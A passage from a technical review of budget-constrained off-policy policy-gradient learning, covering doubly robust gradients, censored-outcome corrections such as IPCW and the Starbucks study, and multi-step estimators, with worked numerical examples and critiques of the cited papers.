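Cross-fitting does not correct for a target policy that has already adapted to the logged data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also stresses this limit.

### Known and estimated costs

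If the cost of each action is known, the model only has to predict the reward. The penalised prediction is m̂ = r̂ − λc, where r̂ is the predicted reward, so the observed error is

(r − λc) − (r̂ − λc) = r − r̂

The cost drops out of the correction and appears only in the first term, where it is exact. The doubly robust figures in the table above are based on this form, which Kubota and colleagues also use.

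When the cost is known only after the decision, it needs its own model ĉ and correction. Suppose an offer is a voucher that costs 2 if redeemed and nothing otherwise, and half of customers redeem it. The expected cost is still 1. If the cost model predicts 0.8 for type 1, the direct method gives a cost gradient of 0.1 instead of the correct 0.125. The doubly robust version gives 0.125 with correct propensities and 0.1125 with the incorrect propensities 0.4 and 0.6.

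Fitting r̂ and ĉ separately is better than fitting a single model to r − λc, which would need refitting whenever λ changes. Errors in reward and cost can also offset each other at one value of λ but not at another, so a combined model that looks accurate at the current λ may be poor after the next update.

A cost model can give a good gradient but a bad estimate of spending. If the model is 0.1 too low for every action, the errors cancel in the gradient, but a policy that spends 0.6 appears to spend 0.5. The firm would then set the multiplier too low. The correction therefore matters at least as much for the estimate of C as for its gradient.

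### A group-constrained policy gradient

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lagrangian and an outcome model to limit inequality instead of spending. Its method, GC-PG, maximises expected reward while keeping the difference in average reward between two groups within a tolerance ε. It uses two multipliers, one for each direction of the gap. The policy update multiplies rewards by 1 − κ in the group that is ahead and by 1 + κ in the other, where κ is the difference between the two multipliers.

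They tested it on three classification datasets about drug use, income and student grades, converted into logged decisions much as in Dudík and colleagues' experiments. They combined three logging policies with five pairings of dataset and grouping, and ran each of the 15 settings 30 times. For income data grouped by gender, with random logging and ε = 0.07, unconstrained training gave an average reward of 0.792 and a gap of 0.165, while GC-PG gave a reward of 0.801 and a gap of 0.061. GC-PG had a smaller average gap than unconstrained training in all 15 settings, but its gap still exceeded ε in six.

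The comparison method, RobinHood, which optimises against a high-probability bound on the gap, exceeded ε in five settings. On the drug data with ε = 0.03, it earned 0.12 to 0.20, less than the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four classes. GC-PG earned 0.49 to 0.52 in the same setting.

Guo and colleagues also applied GC-PG to 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription, where the action is the time of the message. In the log, 73 per cent of women and 69 per cent of men responded. Unconstrained training raised these figures to 80 and 73 per cent, and GC-PG raised them to 79 and 75 per cent. These results depend on the strong assumption that the logged message times can be treated as random, although the pharmacy sent each message as soon as the medicine was ready.

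#### Which gradient GC-PG uses

Guo and colleagues describe a doubly robust estimator for both the policy gradient and the constraint, but their Algorithm 1 uses the doubly robust estimate only to update the multipliers. It updates θ with equation 3.3, which uses only the reward model, so the policy gradient is a direct-method estimate. This can work well if the model accurately predicts differences between actions. But if the experiments followed Algorithm 1, they did not test a doubly robust policy gradient. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this update to θ, because it bounds the gradient's error by the error of the doubly robust value estimate.

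Equation 3.3 also omits the size of each group. The gradient of a group's average reward requires dividing κ by that group's share of the population. With equal groups, the multipliers can compensate by doubling. With shares of 80 and 20 per cent, if the larger group has the higher average reward, the correct factors are 1 − 1.25κ and 1 + 5κ. No single change to κ turns 1 − κ and 1 + κ into those factors.

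Replacing equation 3.3 with the paper's doubly robust version, equation 3.6, would not solve the first problem. Equation 3.6 multiplies the score by one doubly robust value per context, which is the model's prediction for the policy's action plus the model's weighted error on the logged action. The notation does not make clear whether the score is for a freshly sampled action or the logged one, but the gradient is wrong either way.

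Suppose the program samples a new action a′ from the target policy and uses its score. The correction depends on the logged action and outcome, not on a′, so for any given row its average contribution is

wᵢ (rᵢ − λcᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) Σₐ′ πθ(a′ | xᵢ) ∇ log πθ(a′ | xᵢ) = 0

The correction adds noise but does not change the direct method's expected gradient. In the running example with the wrong predictions, the expected gradient is 0.0125, even with perfect propensities.

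If the score is computed for the logged action instead, the correction works, but the model's prediction multiplies the score without a weight. Because 80 per cent of logged type 1 customers got no offer, their scores dominate the average, and the expected gradient is −0.0275.

The remedy is to correct the prediction for the logged action only. Dudík and colleagues do this when they fill in missing outcomes. The estimate for each action a′ is

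m̂(xᵢ, a′) + 1{a′ = aᵢ} (rᵢ − λcᵢ − m̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) / π0(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where 1{a′ = aᵢ} is 1 if a′ is the logged action and 0 otherwise. Take a type 1 customer who got an offer and bought. The penalised reward is 0.9 and the prediction was 0.4, so the estimate for an offer becomes 0.4 + 0.5/0.2 = 2.9, while the estimate for no offer stays at 0.3. Multiplying each estimate by ∇πθ(a′ | xᵢ) and summing over the actions gives exactly ĝ_DR, with its expected value of 0.0375.

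## When outcomes are censored: a retention problem with a spending limit

Suppose a subscription service wants customers to stay for at least six months and can afford retention offers for only some of them. The log shows who got an offer, but many customers' records stop before six months, because they joined recently, changed accounts or opted out of tracking. These records are right-censored, which means the firm knows that the customers had not left by the last date on record, but not what they did afterwards.

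Kubota and colleagues extend the penalised policy gradient to such outcomes. Let Y be the time at which a customer leaves and K the time at which censoring would end the record. The log contains the earlier of the two, T = min(Y, K), and shows which of them it was. For a chosen horizon t, such as six months, define

S(x, a) = P(Y > t | x, a)

G(x, a) = P(K > t | x, a)

The survival probability S is the expected reward, because the firm earns a reward of 1 if the customer is still there at time t. G is the probability that censoring has not ended the record by then.

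### Treating the last record as the departure

A program that ignores censoring treats T as the date of departure and gives a reward of 1 only if T > t. That requires the customer to stay and the record to continue. If Y and K are independent given the context and action, the probability of both is S × G, so the average recorded reward is SG instead of S. The estimated value of a policy is therefore too low, by

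Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) S(x, a) (1 − G(x, a))

Kubota and colleagues prove that this error is the same for plain importance weighting and for the ordinary doubly robust estimator. More data does not reduce it.

If G were the same for everyone, every reward would shrink by the same factor and the best policy within the budget would not change. But if G differs between customers, the firm may favour the wrong ones. Suppose offers raise retention by 0.4 for type 1 and 0.2 for type 2, the same as for purchases in the running example. If G is 0.4 for type 1 and 0.9 for type 2, the apparent gains are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it seems that type 2 should get offers first.

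Differences in censoring between actions can be worse. Suppose that in one context the firm loses track of more customers when it makes an offer than when it doesn't, perhaps because the offer moves them to a new account.

| | Offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability S | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of no censoring by time t, G | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Average recorded reward SG | 0.42 | 0.475 |
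| Penalty λc | 0.05 | 0 |
| True penalised reward, S − λc | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Uncorrected penalised reward, SG − λc | 0.37 | 0.475 |

The true gain from an offer is +0.05, but the uncorrected estimate is −0.105. For a policy with one logit and an offer probability of 0.5, the gradient should be 0.0125 but comes out as −0.026. Training then pushes the offer probability toward zero, even though the offer is worth its price.

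Discarding the customers whose records stopped early leaves too many early leavers in the data, because a customer who leaves after one month needs only one month of records to count, while a customer who stays needs all six. Cui, Kosorok and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with right-censored data via causal survival forests*, also warn that using only complete observations causes bias.

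### Two corrected gradients

The standard correction is inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW), which divides each recorded reward by G. Of 1,000 customers with an offer, 600 stay on average, and the log contains 420 of them at time t. Weighting each by 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 restores the total of 600. Of 1,000 customers without an offer, the log contains 475 who stay, and weighting each by 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 gives a total of 500.

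Kubota and colleagues combine this correction with the two familiar gradient estimators. The version with importance weights alone is IPCW-IPS, where IPS stands for inverse propensity scoring:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (1{Tᵢ > t}/G(xᵢ, aᵢ) − λc(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ∇ log πθ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The version with an outcome model, IPCW-DR, uses a predicted survival probability Ŝ:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ wᵢ (1{Tᵢ > t}/G(xᵢ, aᵢ) − Ŝ(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ∇ log πθ(aᵢ | xᵢ) + Σₐ (Ŝ(xᵢ, a) − λc(xᵢ, a)) ∇πθ(a | xᵢ) ]

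Both formulas treat the cost as known, so they divide only the reward by G. IPCW-IPS weights the cost, while IPCW-DR computes its exact average under the policy's action probabilities.

The proof in their Appendix D.7 starts with the average corrected reward for a given context and action:

E[1{T > t}/G | x, a] = SG/G = S

The corrected reward therefore has the same mean as an uncensored one, and the rest of the proof is the same as without censoring. IPCW-IPS is unbiased for ∇L if the propensities are correct, and IPCW-DR is unbiased if either the propensities or the survival model is correct.

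#### Conditions on the censoring

The first step of the proof assumes that Y and K are independent given the context and action. This fails if, for instance, loyal customers are more likely to opt out of tracking. Suppose that after an offer the record would last until t for 60 per cent of customers who stay and 85 per cent of those who leave, so that the overall rate is still 70 per cent. Dividing by 0.7 then gives a survival probability of 0.36/0.7 = 0.51 instead of 0.6, and the offer again seems not worth its price.

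G must also be above zero for every context and action that matters. Kubota and colleagues do not list this among their assumptions, but their formulas divide by G. If nobody's record lasts beyond five years, no weighting can show how many customers stay for six. Cui and colleagues state the condition and describe the standard remedy, a shorter horizon.

A small positive G causes noise instead of bias. The variance of the corrected reward for a given context and action is S/G − S², compared with S − S² without censoring. For customers with an offer, censoring raises the variance from 0.24 to 0.50, and it would be 5.64 if G were 0.1. The survival model in IPCW-DR does not reduce this part of the variance. *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning for Right Censored Data* (Leete and Kallus, 2019) fills in the missing survival times with a model's predictions instead of dividing by G, so its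 accuracy depends on that model.

### When the censoring model is wrong

The firm usually has to estimate G, and any error in the estimate Ĝ carries over to the gradient. The corrected reward then averages SG/Ĝ. With the right propensities, the expected gradient of both estimators in one context is

Σₐ (SG/Ĝ − λc) ∇πθ

The error does not depend on the survival model, so even a perfect one cannot correct it. "Doubly robust" here covers the propensities and the survival model, and Kubota and colleagues' theorem requires a correct censoring model in every case.

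In the example, suppose half the logged customers got an offer and the analyst's censoring model ignores offers, so Ĝ = 0.825 for everyone. The corrected averages are 0.42/0.825 = 0.509 with an offer and 0.475/0.825 = 0.576 without, so the penalised gain is −0.117, slightly worse than with no correction. The direct method with a perfect survival model would have given the true gain of +0.05.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, uses a correction that gives the survival model a second role. Write Ŝ(u) and Ĝ(u) for the two predictions at time u and ĥ(u) for the predicted rate of censoring. The corrected reward becomes

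1{T > t}/Ĝ(t) + Ŝ(t) [ 1{censored at T ≤ t}/(Ŝ(T)Ĝ(T)) − ∫ ĥ(u)/(Ŝ(u)Ĝ(u)) du ]

where the integral runs from 0 to the earlier of T and t. A customer whose record stops at three months now gets partial credit, based on the predicted chance Ŝ(6)/Ŝ(3) of staying from three months to six. The integral subtracts the credit that the censoring model leads one to expect.

If the censoring model is right, the two added terms cancel on average and the mean is S, even if the survival model is wrong. If the survival model is right at every time up to t, the added terms average S − SG/Ĝ, which brings the mean back to S. With Ĝ = 0.825, the added terms raise the average by 0.091 for customers with an offer and lower it by 0.076 for customers without one.

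Plečko applies this to racial differences in survival after intensive care, not to policy learning. But the same corrected reward could replace 1{T > t}/G in IPCW-DR. The gradient would then be unbiased if the survival model were right, or if the propensities and the censoring model were both right.

*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) compares plain IPCW with the version with added terms, using a deliberately degraded censoring model. Censoring depends sharply on one patient characteristic and is most common among the patients at highest risk. As the fitted censoring model loses that dependence, plain IPCW stops keeping errors to the promised level, but the other version remains valid. Cui and colleagues prefer such a correction for similar reasons, and also because plain IPCW wastes the information in incomplete records.

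### Simulations without a budget

In their experiments, Kubota and colleagues measure restricted mean survival time (RMST), the average survival time with each person's time capped at a horizon τ. With a horizon of two months, a customer who leaves after two weeks counts as half a month and one who stays for a year counts as two months. RMST equals the area under the survival curve from 0 to τ, so integrating an unbiased estimate of that curve gives an unbiased estimate of RMST.

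The simulations have ten possible actions, and the best one depends on interactions between customer characteristics. As the logs grew from 500 to 10,000 rows, the bias of the uncorrected weighted and doubly robust estimators stayed large, while the bias of the corrected versions fell. The uncorrected estimators also got worse quickly as the share of censored outcomes rose from 10 to 50 per cent.

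Policies trained with the corrected estimators improved on the logging policy by more than those trained with uncorrected ones. IPCW-DR outperformed the uncorrected methods and a regression baseline, both when the logging policy chose at random and when it strongly favoured certain actions. None of these policies had a budget, so only the Starbucks study tests the penalised gradient.

### The Starbucks study

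The Starbucks task is to choose among ten types of promotion so that customers buy sooner. "Survival" here means that a customer has not bought yet, so a lower RMST is better. Kubota and colleagues describe the data as real-world, but Towards Data Science's *Implementing a Profitable Promotional Strategy for Starbucks with Machine Learning (Part 1)* explains that Starbucks supplied a simulated dataset that mimics behaviour on its app.

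The experiment adds another layer of simulation. A random survival forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learns purchase times from 60 per cent of the records and is then treated as the truth. Kubota and colleagues also add strong interactions. For one offer, customers with incomes above $65,000 have an RMST 1.5 times as long if they are over 55 and half as long if they are younger. Another offer has a mirror-image rule for lower incomes. Artificial censoring times average 120 hours and depend on income and age.

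Correcting for censoring reduced the mean squared error in evaluating a fixed policy from 217 to 11.8 for weighting (IPCW-IPS) and from 190 to 10.7 for the doubly robust estimator (IPCW-DR). The direct method's error was 30.7. Uncorrected weighting was off by about 15 hours on average, and the two corrected estimators by about one and two hours.

The learning experiment sets the budget at B = 2.82 per customer, 80 per cent of what the logging policy spent. Training aims for 2.77 to leave a safety margin of 0.05. The multiplier starts at 3.0 to keep early policies cheap, and changes with a learning rate of 0.05. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained for 500 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. Each result is an average over 100 trials, tested on 5,000 separate customers, with standard deviations in brackets.

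| Learner | RMST, hours | Cost | Share of trials within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 48.86 (1.21) | 2.54 (0.30) | 0.80 |
| Weighting, uncorrected | 39.61 (1.90) | 2.44 (0.20) | 0.95 |
| Doubly robust, uncorrected | 39.11 (2.06) | 2.51 (0.23) | 0.90 |
| IPCW-IPS | 39.41 (1.73) | 2.43 (0.20) | 0.99 |
| IPCW-DR | 38.16 (1.41) | 2.53 (0.20) | 0.95 |

#### How much the correction helped

With 100 trials, the standard error of each mean is a tenth of the standard deviation. IPCW-DR beat the uncorrected doubly robust learner by 0.95 hours, almost four standard errors of the difference, at nearly the same cost. IPCW-IPS beat uncorrected weighting by only 0.20 hours, less than one standard error, and did slightly worse than the uncorrected doubly robust learner. Both gaps are much smaller than the gap between regression and every gradient method, which is nine hours or more.

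Learning probably gains so much less than evaluation because the artificial censoring does not depend on the offer. For any one customer, this censoring shrinks the apparent difference between two offers at each point in time but does not reverse it. Reversals like the one in the worked example occur only when censoring differs between actions.

The study is also an easy test of the censoring model. The artificial censoring times follow an exponential distribution whose scale depends log-linearly on income and age. This is a special case of the Cox model, the standard regression for event times, which Kubota and colleagues use to estimate G. The propensities were also easy to estimate because the logging policy was close to uniform. The survival model, however, was badly wrong because they deliberately restricted their fitted models to linear forms and customer characteristics.

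#### Spending below the budget

All five learners spent 10 to 14 per cent less than the budget on average, well below even the training target of 2.77. Either the multiplier was still too high at the end of training, or faster purchases did not require the whole budget. The final value of λ would help show which, but the results do not include it. The learners also spent different amounts, so their purchase times are not fully comparable. IPCW-DR, for example, spent 0.10 more per customer than IPCW-IPS.

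The feasibility rates are high mostly because of the unspent money. With a standard deviation of 0.20, a learner that averaged 2.77 would exceed 2.82 in about 40 per cent of trials. Kubota and colleagues attribute the rates to better survival estimates, but uncorrected weighting stayed within budget as often as IPCW-DR.

The table also lacks a comparison with offers that cost the same but ignore customer characteristics. *Estimation and Evaluation of the Resource-Constrained Optimal Dynamic Treatment Rule* (Montoya, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows why this comparison matters, using a randomised trial of 1,189 people starting HIV treatment in Kenya. Cash transfers for on-time clinic visits raised treatment success, which included staying in care for a year, by 9.9 percentage points. The estimated benefit ranged from 7 to 25 points across eight groups. But when Montoya and colleagues limited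 the share of people who could receive transfers, the gains seemed to come from allowing more transfers, not from choosing recipients well. The interactions added to the Starbucks data make targeting more likely to help there.

#### A cost that depends on the purchase

In the Starbucks study, an offer incurs a cost only if the customer buys, so its expected cost is its payout times the probability of a purchase. Censoring can hide the purchase, but the proof assumes that the cost c(x, a) is known and that censoring cannot affect it.

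Suppose an offer pays 5 to each customer who buys in time, 60 per cent of customers do so, and a quarter of those buyers disappear from the records before they buy. The recorded cost averages 2.25 per customer, within a budget of 2.82, but the true average is 3. The published test costs may not have this error, because the simulator has data on every purchase. The description of training is unclear about whether its costs came from the simulator or from the censored records.

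Medical researchers face the same problem when a patient's costs accumulate until death but the records stop earlier. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events*, note that ignoring censoring underestimates such costs, while using only complete records over-represents patients who died early. One established remedy divides each complete cost by the probability that the record would last until that patient's final event. For the offer, the record has to last until the purchase, not until the end of the horizon. If the probability of that is 0.75 for every buyer, the corrected cost is 2.25/0.75 = 3. The cost term in the penalised gradient would need the same correction, as would the spending estimate that sets the multiplier.

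## When decisions come in sequence

An offer this month can change what kind of customer the firm faces next month. Researchers handle such effects by dividing the process into episodes of H steps. At each step t, the policy receives a state sₜ, which serves as the context, and selects an action aₜ. A reward rₜ and a cost cₜ follow, and the next state depends on the current state and action. The budget B now limits the expected total cost of an episode.

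Suppose the firm in the running example can make one offer in each of two months. Every customer starts as type 1. Those who get an offer in month 1 are still type 1 in month 2, and the others become type 2. The purchase rates and logging probabilities for each type are the same as before, and the budget is 1.2 per customer, twice the monthly 0.6. Let m be the probability of an offer in month 1, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities for the two types in month 2, each with its own logit. Then

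V = 0.2 + 0.4m + m(0.2 + 0.4p₁) + (1 − m)(0.3 + 0.2p₂)

C = m + mp₁ + (1 − m)p₂

With all three probabilities at 0.5, V is 0.8 and C is 1. The best feasible policy makes the first offer to 60 per cent of customers, repeats it to all of them, and makes no offers to type 2. It earns 0.92 and spends exactly 1.2. The best multiplier is λ* = 0.35.

Calculating C now requires the number of type 1 customers in month 2 as well as the price of an offer. That number depends on what the policy did in month 1, so the exact cost gradient that needed no weights works only for the first step.

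### The gradient for an episode

Write yₜ = rₜ − λcₜ for the penalised reward at step t and gₜ for the score of the action taken there. The expected future penalised reward after an action is

Q(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)

where Q_r and Q_c are the expected future reward and cost. A proof that a gradient estimator is unbiased for every possible reward also covers y, so at a fixed λ each such estimator carries over once y replaces r. Bounds on the variance need new constants, because the range of y grows with λ.

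The probability of the first t steps of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities contain θ, so the gradient of the logarithm of that product is g₁ + … + gₜ. Applying the score-function identity to each yₜ gives

∇L = E[Σₜ yₜ (g₁ + … + gₜ)]

Each action gets credit for rewards and costs from its own step onwards. At λ = 0.1 and the starting probabilities, the two types are worth the same in month 2, so the month 1 gradient of 0.075 reflects only the immediate gain from an offer. Later in training, when the policy makes offers to all returning type 1 customers and no type 2 customers, a month 1 offer also adds 0.2 to month 2's penalised reward.

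### Whole-episode and step-wise weights

With logged episodes, the importance weights of successive steps multiply. Let wₜ be the weight at step t and w₁:ₜ the product of the weights from step 1 to step t. The whole-episode estimator gives everything in the episode the same weight:

w₁:H (y₁ + … + y_H)(g₁ + … + g_H)

The step-wise estimator weights each penalised reward only by the decisions that led to it:

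Σₜ w₁:ₜ yₜ (g₁ + … + gₜ)

In both cases the program averages the result over the n logged episodes.

To prove that the step-wise estimator is unbiased, take one step t. The logging policy produces a given sequence of states and actions up to that step with probability

p(s₁) π0(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) π0(a₂ | s₂) … π0(aₜ | sₜ)

where P is the transition probability. Multiplying by w₁:ₜ replaces every π0 with πθ and leaves the other factors alone. Writing E₀ and Eθ for averages under the two policies,

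E₀[w₁:ₜ yₜ (g₁ + … + gₜ)] = Eθ[yₜ (g₁ + … + gₜ)] = ∇Eθ[yₜ]

Summing over the steps gives ∇L. The whole-episode estimator has the same mean because, given what has already happened, the later weights average one and their product with any later score averages zero.

The conditions for a single decision must hold at every step. There must be overlap in every state the target policy can reach, and no unrecorded fact may influence both an action and the next state.

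#### How fast the variance grows

Suppose a customer stays type 1 for the whole episode whatever the firm does. The weight at each step is 2.5 with probability 0.2 and 0.625 with probability 0.8, so its square averages 1.5625. The square of the product of the weights averages 1.5625¹⁰, or about 87, over 10 steps and about 7,500 over 20 steps. By effective sample size, 1,000 logged episodes of 10 steps are equivalent to about 12 episodes from the target policy. At 20 steps, about 7,500 logged episodes are equivalent to one.

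Most of the weight falls on very few episodes. The median weight over 20 steps is 0.02. Episodes with ten or more offers make up 0.26 per cent of the log, but on average they account for 59 per cent of the total weight. A typical log of a few hundred episodes contains one such episode or none.

Step-wise weights reduce the problem for early rewards. Over 10 steps, they lower the average squared weight on a reward from 87 to 24, but the last reward is still weighted by the full product.

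Kallus and Uehara conclude that the variance of the step-wise estimator grows exponentially with the horizon. This is true in cases like this one, but their lower bound does not show it. The bound is proportional to C₃²ᴴ, where C₃ is a number that no single weight falls below. Because the weights average one, C₃ cannot exceed one, so the bound does not grow. Using the average squared weight in place of C₃² gives a bound proportional to 1.5625ᴴ.

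### Keeping only the current weight

A popular shortcut avoids the product altogether. Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, train a policy, the actor, together with an estimate of its future rewards, the critic. Their objective averages the policy's future value over the states in the log:

J(θ) = Σₛ d₀(s) Vθ(s)

Here d₀(s) is how often the logging policy visits state s, and Vθ(s) is the target policy's expected future reward from there. The gradient has two parts:

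∇J = Σₛ d₀(s) Σₐ [Q(s, a) ∇πθ(a | s) + πθ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)]

The second part accounts for how changing θ alters later decisions. It is hard to estimate one step at a time, so Degris and colleagues drop it. The first part equals the average over the log of wₜ gₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ), which contains only the current step's weight.

They compared the shortcut with three methods that learn action values, on a car that must climb a hill, a pendulum and a grid world with continuous positions, each with 30 runs and purely random logging. The shortcut performed best on all three tasks and was the only method that learned to reach the goal reliably in the grid world.

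It is still biased, because it weights each state by how often the logging policy visited it. In the two-month example, half of customers are type 1 in month 2 under the target policy, compared with a fifth in the log. The table gives the gradients for month 2 at λ = 0.25, with all offer probabilities at 0.5 and an exact critic.

| Month 2 logit | True gradient | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 only | 0.0188 | 0.0075 |
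| Type 2 only | −0.0063 | −0.0100 |
| One logit shared by both types | 0.0125 | −0.0025 |

With a separate logit for each type, the shortcut changes the size of each gradient but not its sign, so training moves towards the same policy at a different speed. With a shared logit, the two types contribute gradients of opposite sign, and weighting them by the wrong visit frequencies gives their sum the wrong sign.

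Degris and colleagues first claimed a more general guarantee, then limited it in an erratum to policies with separate parameters for every state. For such a policy, the shortcut's gradient is zero exactly where the true gradient is zero, provided that the log covers every state. The policies they tested shared parameters between nearby positions, so the corrected theorem does not explain their test results.

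#### A near-optimal policy that gets worse

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) gives a small counterexample. From a start state, one action leads to state S1 and the other to state S2. The two states are indistinguishable to the policy, but their best actions differ. The logging policy takes the first action a quarter of the time, so it visits S2 three times as often as S1.

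The target policy started close to the best achievable, with a 90 per cent probability of taking the first action in every state. Even with exact value functions, the shortcut raised the probability of the second action in the two indistinguishable states, S1 and S2, because S2 appeared much more often in the log. That made S1 less valuable, so the policy gradually stopped going there. It ended up taking the second action everywhere and performed worse than it had at the start.

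The exact gradient of J uses a different weight for each state, called the emphatic weighting. It adds the state's share of the log to the visits that the target policy would bring from earlier states. In the two-month example, the weight on returning type 1 customers is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 per episode. With this correction, the policy in the counterexample reached the optimum. Half the correction was also enough, and a quarter still worked much better than no correction.

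The emphatic method's theorem is exact for J, so Kallus and Uehara are too harsh in listing the method among those that ignore the difference in state frequencies. But J treats every logged state as a possible starting point, whereas L counts episodes from their real start. Imani and colleagues allow for this with an "interest" function, which can put all the weight on starting states. The weight on returning type 1 customers then becomes 0.5, the correct frequency. However, the running estimate of that weight becomes a product of all the earlier importance weights, so the noise comes back. Even with interest in every state, estimated weightings did clearly worse than exact ones in an 11-state version with longer episodes.

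#### What a budget changes

Without a budget, there is a good argument for the shortcut when each state has its own parameters. Some policy is best from every state at once, so the weight given to each state does not matter. The same argument holds when the reward is r − λc and λ is fixed.

It does not extend to the budget. How much the firm can spend on one kind of customer depends on how many others it will meet and what it spends on them, so real visit frequencies matter even with separate parameters. Suppose the firm estimates its spending with the same shortcut, weighting each logged cost by the current step's weight alone. The estimate for month 1 is correct, but the estimate for month 2 averages over logged customers, only a fifth of whom are type 1. The best policy then appears to cost 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 1.2.

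Because 0.4 of the budget appears unspent, the firm lowers the multiplier and makes more offers. It stops when every customer gets an offer in both months. The firm estimates that this policy costs 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, but the true cost is 2. Averaging future cost over logged states, as J does with future reward, gives 1.1, so the firm would not detect the problem from that estimate either.

A firm can still use the shortcut for the policy update if every state has its own parameters, but it must estimate C with cumulative weights or one of the methods below. The conditions for a stationary point are then the same as with the exact gradient.

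### A doubly robust gradient from small differences

An outcome model can reduce the noise in episodes as it does for single decisions. It now has to predict total future penalised reward. Let Q̂(s, a) be that prediction and V̂(s) its average over the target policy's actions. The doubly robust value estimate works backwards from the end of the episode, with D = 0 after the last step:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

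Huang and Jiang apply their small-difference derivation to this estimate. If the parameter grows by a tiny ε, the weight on data from the current policy is about 1 + εgₜ. Subtracting the two values of Dₜ, dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives

∇Dₜ = ∇V̂(sₜ) + gₜ (yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + ∇Dₜ₊₁ − ∇Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)

The recursion runs back to step 1, where ∇D₁ is the estimate of ∇L. For a log from another policy, the same small change multiplies the weight by 1 + εgₜ, so everything after the first term is multiplied by wₜ:

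∇Dₜ = ∇V̂(sₜ) + wₜ [gₜ (yₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)) + ∇Dₜ₊₁ − ∇Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

If the propensities are correct, this gradient estimate is unbiased for any predictions fixed in advance. When there is only one step and the prediction does not depend on θ, it reduces to the doubly robust gradient for single decisions.

The new component is ∇Q̂, a prediction of how the future value of an action changes with the policy. In the two-month example at λ = 0.1, raising the logit for returning type 1 customers adds value at a rate of 0.075 after an offer in month 1 and nothing otherwise. An estimator without this prediction is noisier because its result depends on which customers got the first offer. The program can fit Q̂ and ∇Q̂ separately, and setting ∇Q̂ to zero recovers a method from 2019. If both predictions are exact and the environment is deterministic, the gradient estimated from the current policy's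 data has no variance.

Huang and Jiang tested the version of their estimator for current-policy data on CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps. They saved the policy every five training iterations, estimated its true gradient from 10,000 episodes and measured each estimator's error on another 500. Their estimator had over 60 per cent less variance than the standard policy gradient for every saved policy. Its advantage over more sophisticated baselines was largest in the first ten iterations and shrank later, when longer episodes made future values harder to predict. In 150 full training trials, it also reached near-optimal performance with less data than the others.

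The estimator requires extra computation. For each state and action in the data, the program simulated 20 further trajectories of up to 30 steps in a learned model of the environment, just to estimate ∇Q̂. The tests had no cost budget and used no logged data from another policy. With such data, the estimator still contains products of weights, so its variance can also grow exponentially.

### Replacing products with visit ratios

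The product w₁:ₜ describes the whole history of an episode, but often most of that history is irrelevant. If the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the process is Markov, and two histories that arrive at the same state can share a weight. Averaging w₁:ₜ over all histories that end in state s and action a gives the state-action density ratio:

μₜ(s, a) = [Pθ(sₜ = s) / P₀(sₜ = s)] × [πθ(a | s) / π0(a | s)]

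The first factor is the ratio of how often the two policies reach the state at step t. It equals one for the customer who stays type 1 whatever happens, so the weight at step 20 is 2.5 or 0.625, and its average square is 1.5625 instead of 7,500. The current-weight shortcut is exactly right in this case.

Kallus and Uehara build an estimator on these ratios. Write q and v for the true future values that Q̂ and V̂ predict. For one episode, the value estimate behind it is

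v₁ + Σₜ μₜ (yₜ + vₜ₊₁ − qₜ)

which is a prediction plus weighted prediction errors, as with one decision. Differentiating gives

∇v₁ + Σₜ [∇μₜ (yₜ + vₜ₊₁ − qₜ) + μₜ (∇vₜ₊₁ − ∇qₜ)]

The program has to fit four functions, q, ∇q, μ and ∇μ, with cross-fitting. With a cost budget, q and ∇q each split into a reward part and a cost part, but both parts use the same density ratio μ and its gradient ∇μ.

The bias consists of products of errors. An error in μ multiplies an error in ∇q or ∇v, and an error in ∇μ multiplies an error in q or v. The estimator is therefore consistent in three cases:

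- μ and ∇μ are right;
- q and ∇q are right;
- μ and q are right.

The program computes ∇v from both q and ∇q, so getting only ∇μ and ∇q right is not enough. An error in q passes into ∇v, where it multiplies the error in μ.

If these products shrink faster than 1/√n, the estimator attains the lowest large-sample error possible for a Markov process when nothing more is assumed about the form of the process. Kallus and Uehara bound that error by a constant times H⁴/n. The total reward and the sum of scores can each grow in proportion to H, so their product can grow as H² and its square as H⁴. Doubling a long horizon therefore multiplies the bound by about 16. By comparison, going from 10 to 20 steps in the example with type 1 customers multiplied the average squared weight by 87.

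However, the constant includes the largest density ratio, which may grow with the horizon. In the two-month example, a customer's type in month 2 reveals what happened in month 1. The ratio for a returning customer who gets a second offer is therefore 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, the same as the product of weights. Adding every past offer to the state makes the Markov assumption more believable, but the firm then loses the benefit of using density ratios instead of products of weights.

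Kallus and Uehara also bound the error over all parameter values at once, so the bound still holds when training reuses the same log at every step.

#### A test with 50 steps

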